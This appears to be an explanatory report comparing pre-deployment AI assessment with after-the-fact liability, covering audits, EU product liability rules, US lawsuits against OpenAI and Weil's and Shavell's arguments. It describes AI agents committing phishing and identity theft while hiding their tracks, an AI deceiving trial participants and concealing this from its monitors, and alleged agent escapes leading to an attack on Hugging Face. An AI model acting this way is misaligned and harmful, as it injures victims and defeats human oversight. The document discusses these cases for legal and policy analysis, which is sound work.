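# Assessing AI systems before deployment or after harm, and the limits of non-binding assessment

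## What separates assessment before release from liability after harm?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can turn down a qualified job applicant, give a patient false medical information or help a criminal break into a computer network. Society can deal with such harms before the system goes into use, by examining it and withholding or changing it if it fails, or afterwards, by holding whoever built or ran it responsible for the damage. Lawyers and economists use *ex ante* (Latin for "from before") for checks and duties that apply before a system goes into use, and *ex post* ("from after") for the compensation, fines and bans that follow harm or a breach of a rule.

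Both approaches are much older than AI. A restaurant may have to pass a safety inspection before it opens, and a customer who falls ill after eating there can sue. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, illustrates ex post regulation with a company's liability for harm from a drug already on sale. The AI equivalent is liability for harm from the use of an AI product.

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) distinguishes three points at which the law can intervene. It can prevent an act, as when an authority refuses permission to run a nuclear power plant. It can penalise the act itself, as when a hotel is fined for operating without the required sprinklers, whether or not a fire breaks out. Or it can apply only after harm occurs, as tort law does by letting injured people sue for compensation. The sprinkler fine, like a fine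 for skipping an AI assessment, doesn't fit neatly into a simple split between before and after, because the duty applies in advance but the penalty follows only once the duty has been breached.

Writers also use "ex ante" for different periods. AI Now Institute's 2024 study of the US Food and Drug Administration, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, uses it to mean "premarket". *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) uses it only for the time before training begins, and calls the time between training and deployment "ex interim". In the broad sense, both periods are ex ante because nobody has yet relied on the system or been harmed by it.

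### From design to lawsuit

A system's life starts with design, when the developer decides what it is for, what data it will learn from and what kind of model to build. Some rules already apply at this stage. A legislature can forbid certain inputs or purposes, or make the work unlawful without a licence from an authority. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that states should do more at this stage, by deciding which systems are too risky to build and requiring guarantees of safety before development starts.

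Training then produces a model that a tester can examine. Gillis and colleagues see this as the main opportunity that algorithms offer regulators, and one that human decision-makers often don't offer. A recruiter who relies on judgement may have no written policy to inspect in advance. A trained model is a mathematical object, so a tester can run thousands of old applications through it before an employer uses it on new ones.

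A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may use a new model for its own research well before any customer sees it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that even a model that never reaches an outside user can cause harm. Internal use is a form of deployment, so a test in the week before public release may come too late to count as a check before use.

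Release means making the system available to people outside the company. The tools at this point include approval by an authority, tests by outsiders and a published account of the results. Each later update is partly a new release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer alters the model or the software around it and as users change their habits. An assessment of version one is ex ante for that version, but its relevance to version four depends on what has changed in between.

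Ex post tools are used after an incident. The developer or the authorities investigate, a regulator may fine the company or order it to withdraw the product, and people who suffered a loss may sue. In a lawsuit, the design documents and test results from the earlier stages become evidence.

### When, by whom and with what force

A statement that a company had a system assessed before release specifies when the assessment happened, but not who did it or whether it had any legal backing.

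The checker may be the developer, an auditor the developer pays, a body with no tie to the developer, or the state. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) classifies checks by the checker's interest in the result. The product's provider does a first-party check. Someone with a user's interest in the product, such as an employer considering buying hiring software, does a second-party check. A third-party checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An outside consultant working on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party.

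According to Brundage and colleagues, when frontier developers give outside assessors access to non-public information, they typically do so through individually negotiated contracts, and the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor paid on such terms may be much less independent in practice than it is formally.

An assessment is binding if the law requires it and imposes a penalty or blocks release when it is missing or failed. It is non-binding if it rests on a promise, guideline or standard that no authority can enforce. This does not depend on who does the assessing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but they have tested frontier models by agreement with the developers. Even so, Brundage and colleagues credit those tests with finding safety problems that developers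 fixed before release. A private auditor's work, by contrast, can be compulsory. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) classifies New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, as "hard governance", as opposed to the "soft governance" of voluntary standards.

| Check or sanction | When | Who acts | Does the law enforce it? |
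|---|---|---|---|
| A developer tests its new model under its own safety policy | Before release | The developer | No |
| A government institute tests the model by agreement | Before release | The state | No |
| An auditor checks a hiring tool for bias under New York City's law | Before use | An independent auditor | Yes |
| A regulator fines a company for skipping a required assessment | After the breach, with or without harm | The state | Yes |
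| A court awards damages to an injured person | After harm | A court, once the injured person sues | Yes |
| A developer chooses to publish its own review of an incident | After harm | The developer | No |

### What the different checks are called

"Assessment" is the widest term. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures the properties of an AI system or the organisation running it, checks whether a specific claim is true, or does both. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, for example by counting how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) describes an impact assessment as a study of how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society. An audit is a qualified party's systematic examination of evidence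 to establish whether an organisation's claims are accurate or whether it meets the applicable standards. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. If the provider makes that statement about its own product, the standards bodies call it a declaration.

Not everyone uses these meanings. Hadley reserves "assessment" for checks that are not independent and "audit" for those that are, while ISO/IEC list a consultant's internal audits among first-party activities. Whether a document is labeled an "assessment" or an "audit" is therefore poor evidence of who did the work. According to a note in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

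### What testing can reveal, and what only use can

In one invented case, a company sells software that reads job applications and picks candidates for an employer to interview. In another, a frontier developer has finished training a general-purpose model and plans to offer it to the public.

Gillis and colleagues formalize what can be known at each stage. Their main example is a lender, but the same framework applies to hiring. Let τ be the information in the training data, and let *f* be the policy the company derives from it, a function that takes facts about an applicant and returns a decision. Let θ be the state of the world in which the company uses *f*, including who actually applies. Before training, a regulator can observe neither τ nor *f* and can only restrict the company to a permitted set of policies. After training, the regulator can inspect *f* and judge it in light of τ.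 The results of using *f* also depend on θ, which nobody can observe until the software is live.

Suppose that, on a test set of past applications, the screening software picks 30% of the men and 29% of the women. The employer then advertises in new places and attracts women with different career histories, whom the software scores lower, and the figure for women drops to 20% even though the software hasn't changed. Before release, an assessor could have found out which facts the software relies on, what it predicts and whether its training data resembled the applicants the company expected, and could have tested it on several plausible pools of applicants. But the assessor could not have observed who would actually apply, or whether recruiters would read the rejected applications or ignore them, until the software was in use. An early test is more informative when the training data closely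 match the people who later apply.

Before the frontier model is released, the developer can measure skills such as hacking, or knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and outside testers can attack the model's safeguards, but they cannot try everything the public will. CFG recalls that, despite thorough testing beforehand, Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threats after its launch and users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release. These examples illustrate the sort of fault that turns up in use, but they come from the first wave of public chatbots, so they do not show how many faults present-day tests miss.

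A model can also become more dangerous when other people modify it. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards by training it further on a handful of examples, and according to CFG, this may cost as little as $200. Tools that a developer or customer builds around a model can also give it dangerous abilities, such as skill at deception or cyberattack, that a test of the model alone would not find.

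The cases also differ in when the danger starts. The screening software can't reject real applicants until an employer uses it. A dangerous frontier model is a hazard even while it is on the developer's servers, because someone may steal it or release it by mistake. CFG cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. A check just before release may therefore be too late for the frontier model, though it is early enough for the screening software.

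### Late penalties for early duties

Suppose the law requires the software company to assess its product for bias before selling it, and the company fails to do so. A regulator finds out a year later and fines it. The fine comes ex post, but it enforces an ex ante duty, so the company owes it even if the software has treated every applicant fairly, just as the hotel owner pays when there has been no fire. The fine cannot make the assessment happen on time, but it can persuade the next company to do its assessment if that company thinks it would be caught. A ban does somewhat more because it also keeps the unassessed product off the market from then on.

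Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage of development that a rule governs from the stage at which someone checks compliance. The check can come at the same stage as the conduct or later, but not earlier, because nobody can inspect a model that does not yet exist. For example, a regulator could enforce a ban on using an applicant's sex as an input by reviewing the company's plans, examining the finished model, or investigating after complaints come in. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, allows such later checks on systems already in use.

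Cost is the main reason to wait. Examining a complex model may cost far more than checking hiring statistics. Let *k* be the cost of examining one model, *m* the cost of monitoring one company's results, and *p* the share of companies whose results look bad enough to justify a full examination. Examining every model in advance costs *k* per company, while monitoring every company and examining only the suspicious cases costs *m* + *pk*. With invented figures of $100,000 for *k*, $5,000 for *m* and one in ten for *p*, the cost falls from $100,000 to $15,000 per company. This calculation leaves out the harm to applicants whom the software wrongly rejects in the meantime. Gillis and colleagues accept that late scrutiny is a problem where authorities need to act at once to stop continuing or widespread harm. Some harm also can't be reversed afterward. For example, fining a developer doesn't recover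 a frontier model that a thief has already copied.

Enforcement after harm also depends on records. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* argues that record-keeping and documentation inside AI companies would provide "legal hooks" for ex post enforcement. A company that had to record its test results before release will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the fault.

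A legislature can use both approaches together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a regime in which companies must meet a safety standard before they may act and must also pay for any harm they cause. A claim brought after harm can also depend on decisions made much earlier. In US law, a disparate impact case starts from results, such as a screening tool selecting men at a higher rate than women. The court's main question is then whether the employer had a business justification for the tool, which requires looking at what the designers meant it to predict. Courts also examine earlier conduct in negligence cases, because a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

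## How does liability for AI harm work?

A person who sues over harm from an AI system has to prove several things, and loses the case if they fail to prove any one of them. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil lists the elements of a negligence claim as duty, breach, causation and damages. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to take care and breached it, and the breach must have caused a loss that the law recognises. If the claim succeeds, the court decides on a remedy, usually money.

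Two hypothetical claimants would fare very differently. The first is a woman rejected for a job by an employer's screening software, which selects 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The second asks a chatbot about a medicine, takes the dose it recommends and ends up in hospital.

### A claim in negligence

The applicant first has to find someone who owed her a duty of care. She applied to the employer, which bought the software from a company she has never heard of. That company may have built it on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. Common-law courts readily accept a duty not to injure strangers physically but are much more reluctant to accept a duty not to cause them purely financial loss, so the patient can establish a duty more easily than she can. The long supply chain also lets each company blame another. The developer didn't know that anyone would use the model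 to rank job applicants, the software company didn't choose the cut-off score, and the employer didn't design the model or the software.

Breach means a failure to take reasonable care, and Weil argues that courts apply this test narrowly. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the company followed well-established safety practices and not whether it should have built such a system at all. Voluntary standards can be evidence of what those practices are. This narrow approach may help the applicant, because comparing selection rates for men and women is a familiar, inexpensive check, and a company that never did it has omitted a specific precaution.

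Existing liability law is harder to apply when an AI system behaves unpredictably. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks so well that even a careful user would not notice. To win against the developer under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that it failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no known precaution of that kind.

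The applicant will probably fail to prove causation if she has only statistics. Suppose that properly tested software would have selected 30 of every 100 women, the 20 whom the actual software selected and ten more. A woman picked at random from the 80 rejected then has a one in eight chance of being among the ten who lost an interview. Common-law courts generally require proof that causation is more likely than not, so the selection rates don't prove her case, even though they show that the software denied some women an interview. She needs evidence about her own application. The software company could rerun it through a corrected version, but only if the company kept the old version and a court makes it cooperate.

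Even then, she has lost only an interview, so the court has to put a monetary value on her chance of getting the job. The patient, by contrast, can point to hospital bills. But opacity may be a bigger problem for the patient, because a chatbot can give a different answer each time and its developer may be unable to explain why it answered with that dose. According to a document on AI liability circulated by the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, victims may find it hard or far too costly to work out whom to sue and to prove their case, because AI is complex, autonomous and opaque.

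The applicant may do better with a disparate impact claim under US discrimination law, because the selection rates are the easiest thing for her to show.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

Product liability depends on the product's defects rather than the company's conduct. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without showing that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. No court has decided a case under it yet. Older products stay under the 1985 rules it replaces, but the law treats a substantially modified product as new. According to the directive's recitals (its opening explanatory paragraphs), a software update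 or an AI system's continued learning can amount to such a modification. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a big enough update.

The claimant doesn't have to establish a duty of care, because the directive lists who is liable, starting with the manufacturer. Software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. Information isn't a product, so the developer may dispute the patient's claim by comparing the chatbot's answer to a passage in an e-book, which the directive doesn't cover. The patient will reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer.

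The applicant can't claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional property and data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. She keeps any claims she has under other laws.

The patient's claim depends on whether the product was defective, rather than on whether anyone breached a duty. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, allowing for foreseeable use and some foreseeable misuse. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe, so a line on the screen advising users to consult a doctor would not settle the matter. Unpredictability doesn't in itself excuse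 the developer either. According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer whose design allows a product to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that results.

However, a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew, and the relevant period includes the time when the product was still under the company's control. This defence looks weak against the patient, because it has been common knowledge for years that chatbots invent medical facts. It looks stronger when a model fails in a way no researcher has seen before, which is the kind of failure that worries people most about frontier models. Member states can choose, within limits, not to apply the defence, so the outcome may vary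 by country.

The directive's main response to opacity is in its rules on evidence. The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the patient has made the claim plausible, for example with the chat log and hospital records, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

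- the company fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breached mandatory safety requirements that exist to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

According to a legal overview from Chambers, the safety requirements relevant to liability include the AI Act's product safety requirements. A developer that ignores them before selling a system therefore also weakens its position in a later lawsuit.

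If the defect is of a kind that typically causes such damage, the court presumes the causal link too. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to get this help. The company can rebut all these presumptions, and the EU deliberately chose not to reverse the burden of proof.

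A long supply chain also weakens the patient's case less than it would in negligence. If a company built its health app on a defective model, both the company and the model's developer can be liable, and the patient can recover the full amount from either, leaving the two to divide the cost between them. The app company can't reduce what it owes on the grounds that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm, and it can't exclude liability in its terms of use. A business is liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on someone else's system, or if it substantially modifies a system outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. If the developer is outside the EU, the importer is liable as well. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and generally no more than ten years after the product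 goes on the market.

It is debatable how strict this liability really is. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2023) calls the Commission's proposal "supposedly strict". A claimant who must show that software was less safe than people may expect will often have to argue about what a competent developer could have done, which is close to arguing about fault. Truly strict liability would make the company pay for the harm regardless. Hacker recommends it for high-risk systems that shouldn't harm anyone, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. For systems that unavoidably disadvantage some people because they are meant to rank and reject, such as credit scoring, he would only presume a defect and a causal link and let the company rebut both. Hiring software is also meant to rank and reject people. An employer with 50 applicants for one job has to turn down 49 of them, and it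 would make no sense for the software company to compensate them all.

### The AI liability law that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault under national law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. Hacker points out that the directive would have allowed claims against businesses using AI as well as those making it, and could have covered violations of fundamental rights and purely financial loss. It might therefore have helped the rejected applicant claim against both the software company and the employer, although she would still have had to find out that software had turned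 her down.

In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The official reason, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, was "No foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after a Paris summit where US vice president JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have played a part, but that the proposal's prospects looked poor before the summit. The European Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Axel Voss, the member in charge of the file, disagreed and accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach", the law firm Wiggin reports. Some lawmakers and governments tried to save the proposal, but Kroet (2025),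 in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, reported in July that they had failed. The official notice of withdrawal followed in October 2025.

*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the argument resumed a year later, in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, and Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That reply addresses concerns about unregulated companies better than concerns about uncompensated people, because a fine under the AI Act doesn't go to the victim.

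Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a new law to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have sharpened the dispute over who is responsible for harm before commercial deployment. The revised product liability rules help little with such harm. A developer has a defence if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose servers were damaged by an escaped agent would need another legal basis for its claim.

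### Lawsuits in the United States

American claimants are using several bodies of law, and most of the recent cases concern chatbots. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the complaints, which allege that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its product was safe when it was harmful.

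Alleging deception changes what a state has to prove. The state can compare what the company told parents with what the company had learned from its own staff and tests. It has much less need to explain why a model gave a particular answer, so the model's opacity is less of an obstacle and the case depends more on the company's internal records.

People who sue for their own injuries can't avoid the question of causation in this way. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation, filed four such suits with co-counsel in San Francisco on the day the states sued. It had already filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's courts. Many of those now form a single coordinated proceeding, which it expects the new suits to join. A fifth private suit, a proposed class action over children's data, was filed in federal court. The October cases are all at an early stage, and their allegations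 have not been proved. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI has responded to the states by pointing to the protections for children it has built into ChatGPT.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November 2026, is about harm during testing. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, but removed safeguards from them for experiments and ran them in a flawed test environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped,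 and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of agents over 80 times during testing.

If the court accepts this theory, it will help defendants much less to argue that an agent's behavior was unpredictable. A developer may not be able to foresee which system an agent will attack, or how, but can still foresee that agents with hacking skills and weak containment will attack something. Similarly, a dog owner who leaves the gate open can foresee that the dog will bite someone without knowing whom.

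OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That argument could help OpenAI if the court compares its precautions with its competitors'. But in making it, OpenAI also comes close to conceding that the danger was known, which is the basis of California's case. The company says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

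California relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than on negligence. A public nuisance is a danger or interference that affects the public generally. California therefore isn't claiming compensation as an injured party. It seeks civil penalties and orders requiring OpenAI to give up profits from the practices in question and change those practices, so a lawsuit after one incident could impose duties that apply before the next. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit has filed a separate suit to hold OpenAI liable for the break-in.

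### Weil's case for making tort law central

Weil would go further than any of these suits and charge developers for disasters that didn't happen but could have. His paper *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) treats AI risk as a negative externality, because a developer gets the benefits of training and deploying a powerful model while other people bear much of the risk. The standard remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax works for carbon dioxide because the effect of each ton is fairly clear, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, Weil thinks it is hard to predict how much risk a lab's decision adds but comparatively easy to trace harm to the system that caused it, which favours liability.

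Weil sees several practical advantages in liability. Regulators need some agreement on the risks before they can write rules, and experts disagree sharply about AI. Liability doesn't require anyone to list the dangers in advance, because the developer pays for whatever harm occurs. Developers are also better placed than an agency to work out which precautions are worth their cost, and if they expect to pay for the damage, they have a reason to look for new precautions instead of stopping at the required ones. Weil adds that customers can leave a company that harms them, while a stranger whose identity an AI agent has stolen never had any bargaining power. And unlike a fine, a successful claim compensates the person who was hurt. These are arguments about incentives, not findings about how AI companies have reacted to lawsuits.

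Ordinary negligence wouldn't achieve all of this, because a company that has taken the accepted precautions owes nothing and so has little reason to invent better ones. Weil therefore wants strict liability, which American courts already apply to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he helped design, is narrower but would have a similar result. The developer would be liable if the claimant proved that the AI system's conduct would be a tort, or civil wrong, if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victims in the example of the agent that steals identities would no longer have to show which precaution was missing.

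Very large harms need something else. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs a trillion dollars, and there may be no functioning court to order it to. Weil would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, in "near-miss" cases where a system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that deceives people into taking part and hides this from the humans and the AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

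0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Shared among the participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

The punitive award depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury puts it at 0.02% instead, the award falls to $200 million, and at 2% it rises to $20 billion. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem but replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be needs the same estimate, and needs it before any system has failed. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation, which in his example is 200. He believes that state courts could change the malice or recklessness requirement, as could legislatures.

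The scheme also works only if near misses are fairly common, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a deployment carrying this $2 billion risk has a one in ten chance of producing a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The developer would then pay an average of $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the risk it has created, unless courts multiplied the award by ten to make up for the cases that never arise. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce no near misses, so its developer would pay no punitive damages.

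Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argued in *Lawfare* that tort law should mostly fill gaps until meaningful regulation is in place. By his account, they doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. They also fear that legal doctrine will develop too slowly, and that a developer who underestimates the danger will carry on despite the liability.

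On innovation, he replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that if AI benefits society in ways developers can't charge for, the government should subsidise those benefits directly. He adds that strict liability is simpler for courts than negligence because they don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. He largely accepts the point about speed and proposes that legislatures set out the liability rules before the first big case.

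They also disagree about whether nuclear power is a good model for AI. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped nuclear operators' liability, required them to insure up to the cap and left the public to bear the rest. Operators were also subject to detailed safety regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that a similar system might suit AI. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of arbitrarily capable AI, so developers should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. This is a good reason not to cap developers' liability, but a weaker argument against regulation, since the same lack of knowledge makes it hard for developers, insurers and juries to judge the risk.

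Another critic, Kevin Frazier, fears that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil replies that strict liability doesn't prescribe compliance steps that could differ between states, although he sees a case for federal liability rules.

He concedes that tort law can't deal with election interference, or with harm whose cause is too remote. For example, if Meta publishes a model, and Chinese labs learn enough from it to put pressure on OpenAI, which then rushes out an unsafe model, no court will hold Meta responsible. He accepts that some direct regulation of open-source releases may be necessary, and that security rules and government help may be needed against hackers working for foreign states.

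Weil proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, to deal with developers who underrate the danger. A company could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it at a price the company could afford, or persuaded investors to put up the capital instead. Weil admits this is "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation in advance.

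## When does a safety rule do better than liability?

In the 1980s, economists formally analyzed the question that now divides Weil and his critics. Whether liability or a safety standard works better depends on the activity, so the answer may differ for hiring software and a frontier model.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) bases the choice between a safety rule and liability on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

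People who create a risk often know more about it than an authority does, which favours liability. In one of Shavell's examples, a man cutting down a tree in his garden knows much better than any authority whether it might land on his neighbour's garage. If he expects to pay for the damage, he has a reason to use what he knows. Judging other risks requires medical or ecological expertise, which an authority is more likely to have. Some risks, such as driving fast past a school, are so obvious that an authority can write a rule without private information.

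Liability deters much less when the injurer can't pay for the harm, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment the same as one for $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on its safety, because the company can't lose more than it has.

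An injurer also pays nothing if nobody sues. Lung cancer can appear decades after its cause, and the patient may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Sometimes many people are harmed, but each loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than a safety rule, because courts and lawyers are needed only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike.

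### The model and its numbers

Shavell also turned these ideas, apart from administrative cost, into a mathematical model. Each party spends an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If an accident causes harm *h*, the ideal amount of care minimises the total of spending and expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*

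A party with assets *y* can't pay more than *y*, and pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*. It therefore minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Liability produces ideal care only if a lawsuit is certain and the party can pay in full.

The regulator in the model can force everyone to take care, whatever their assets, but it knows only the average harm, E(*h*). It has to set a single standard *s* that minimises

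*s* + *p*(*s*)·E(*h*)

This standard is too strict for parties who would cause little harm and too lax for those who would cause a lot.

In Shavell's numerical example, harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and *p*(*x*) = e^(−0.1*x*). Ideal care is then 10·ln(0.1*h*), which is $69 for the least dangerous party and $92 for the most dangerous. The average harm is $55,000, so a regulator acting alone sets a standard of 10·ln(5,500), or $86.12. The table compares three combinations of assets and chance of suit. Total cost is spending on care plus expected harm, averaged over all parties and calculated from the formula.

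| Assets and chance of suit | Care under liability alone | Total cost, liability alone | Total cost, standard alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $68 to $89 | $95 | $96 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $65 to $84 | $96 | $96 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $62 to $80 | $99 | $96 | $86.12 |

With assets of $80,000, the $70 standard affects only parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. Everyone else already spends more for fear of a lawsuit, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability. With assets of $60,000, no one spends more than $80 for fear of a lawsuit, so liability adds nothing to a standard of $86.12, and regulation alone is best. With assets of $70,000, the formula puts the costs of liability and the standard within ten cents of each other, with the standard costing slightly less, although Shavell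 describes liability as better.

Shavell concludes that using both a safety standard and liability is generally best, unless liability is so weak that it changes nobody's behaviour or so complete that a standard adds nothing. But in his example, adding the best standard to liability saves less than a cent per party when assets are $80,000, and only about 14 cents when they are $70,000. Shavell estimates that an accident happens about three times in 10,000 and suggests $200 as the cost of dealing with each one, so liability costs about six cents per party to administer. A one-dollar inspection would cost more than adding a standard saves.

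The differences are much larger if the possible harm far exceeds what the injurer owns. An invented case uses the same formula, but with every amount in millions of dollars. A developer with $10 billion has a model that could cause $55 billion of harm, and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%. Ideally, the developer would spend $86.1 million on care, leaving a 1 in 5,500 chance of disaster. Under liability alone, it spends $62.1 million, leaving a 1 in 500 chance. It saves $24 million, but expected harm rises by $100 million, from $10 million to $110 million. Most of the shortfall in care comes from the developer's inability to pay for the full harm. Even if a lawsuit were certain, it would spend only $69.1 million. A developer that could pay in full would spend $79.2 million with the chance of a lawsuit still at 50%.

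A regulator can do better than liability only if its estimate of the harm is good enough. If it estimated the harm at a tenth of its true size, it would set the standard at $63.1 million of care, which is hardly an improvement on liability. If it overestimated the harm tenfold, it would require about $109 million. In this example, the underestimate raises the total cost by $67 million and the overestimate by $14 million, so a standard that is too strict is safer than one that is too lax. But these figures assume that the regulator knows how much safety each million dollars buys.

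Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something the parties don't. Suppose each party knows part of the harm it could cause, but only the regulator knows the rest, which is the same for everyone and could be nothing, $10,000 or $20,000. If each party has assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard alongside liability is zero when the hidden amount is nothing, $70 when it is $10,000 and $81 when it is $20,000. The regulator's information matters most when the danger is greater than companies think.

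How much care a company takes also depends on the type of liability. Weil prefers strict liability, but Shavell finds that companies unable to pay in full for the harm they cause may take more care under negligence, because they then owe nothing if they have taken enough care. In the invented case, a developer with just over $40 billion would spend the ideal $86.1 million on care under negligence, but only about $76 million under strict liability. With $10 billion, it would spend $62.1 million under either rule.

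### When courts are hard to predict

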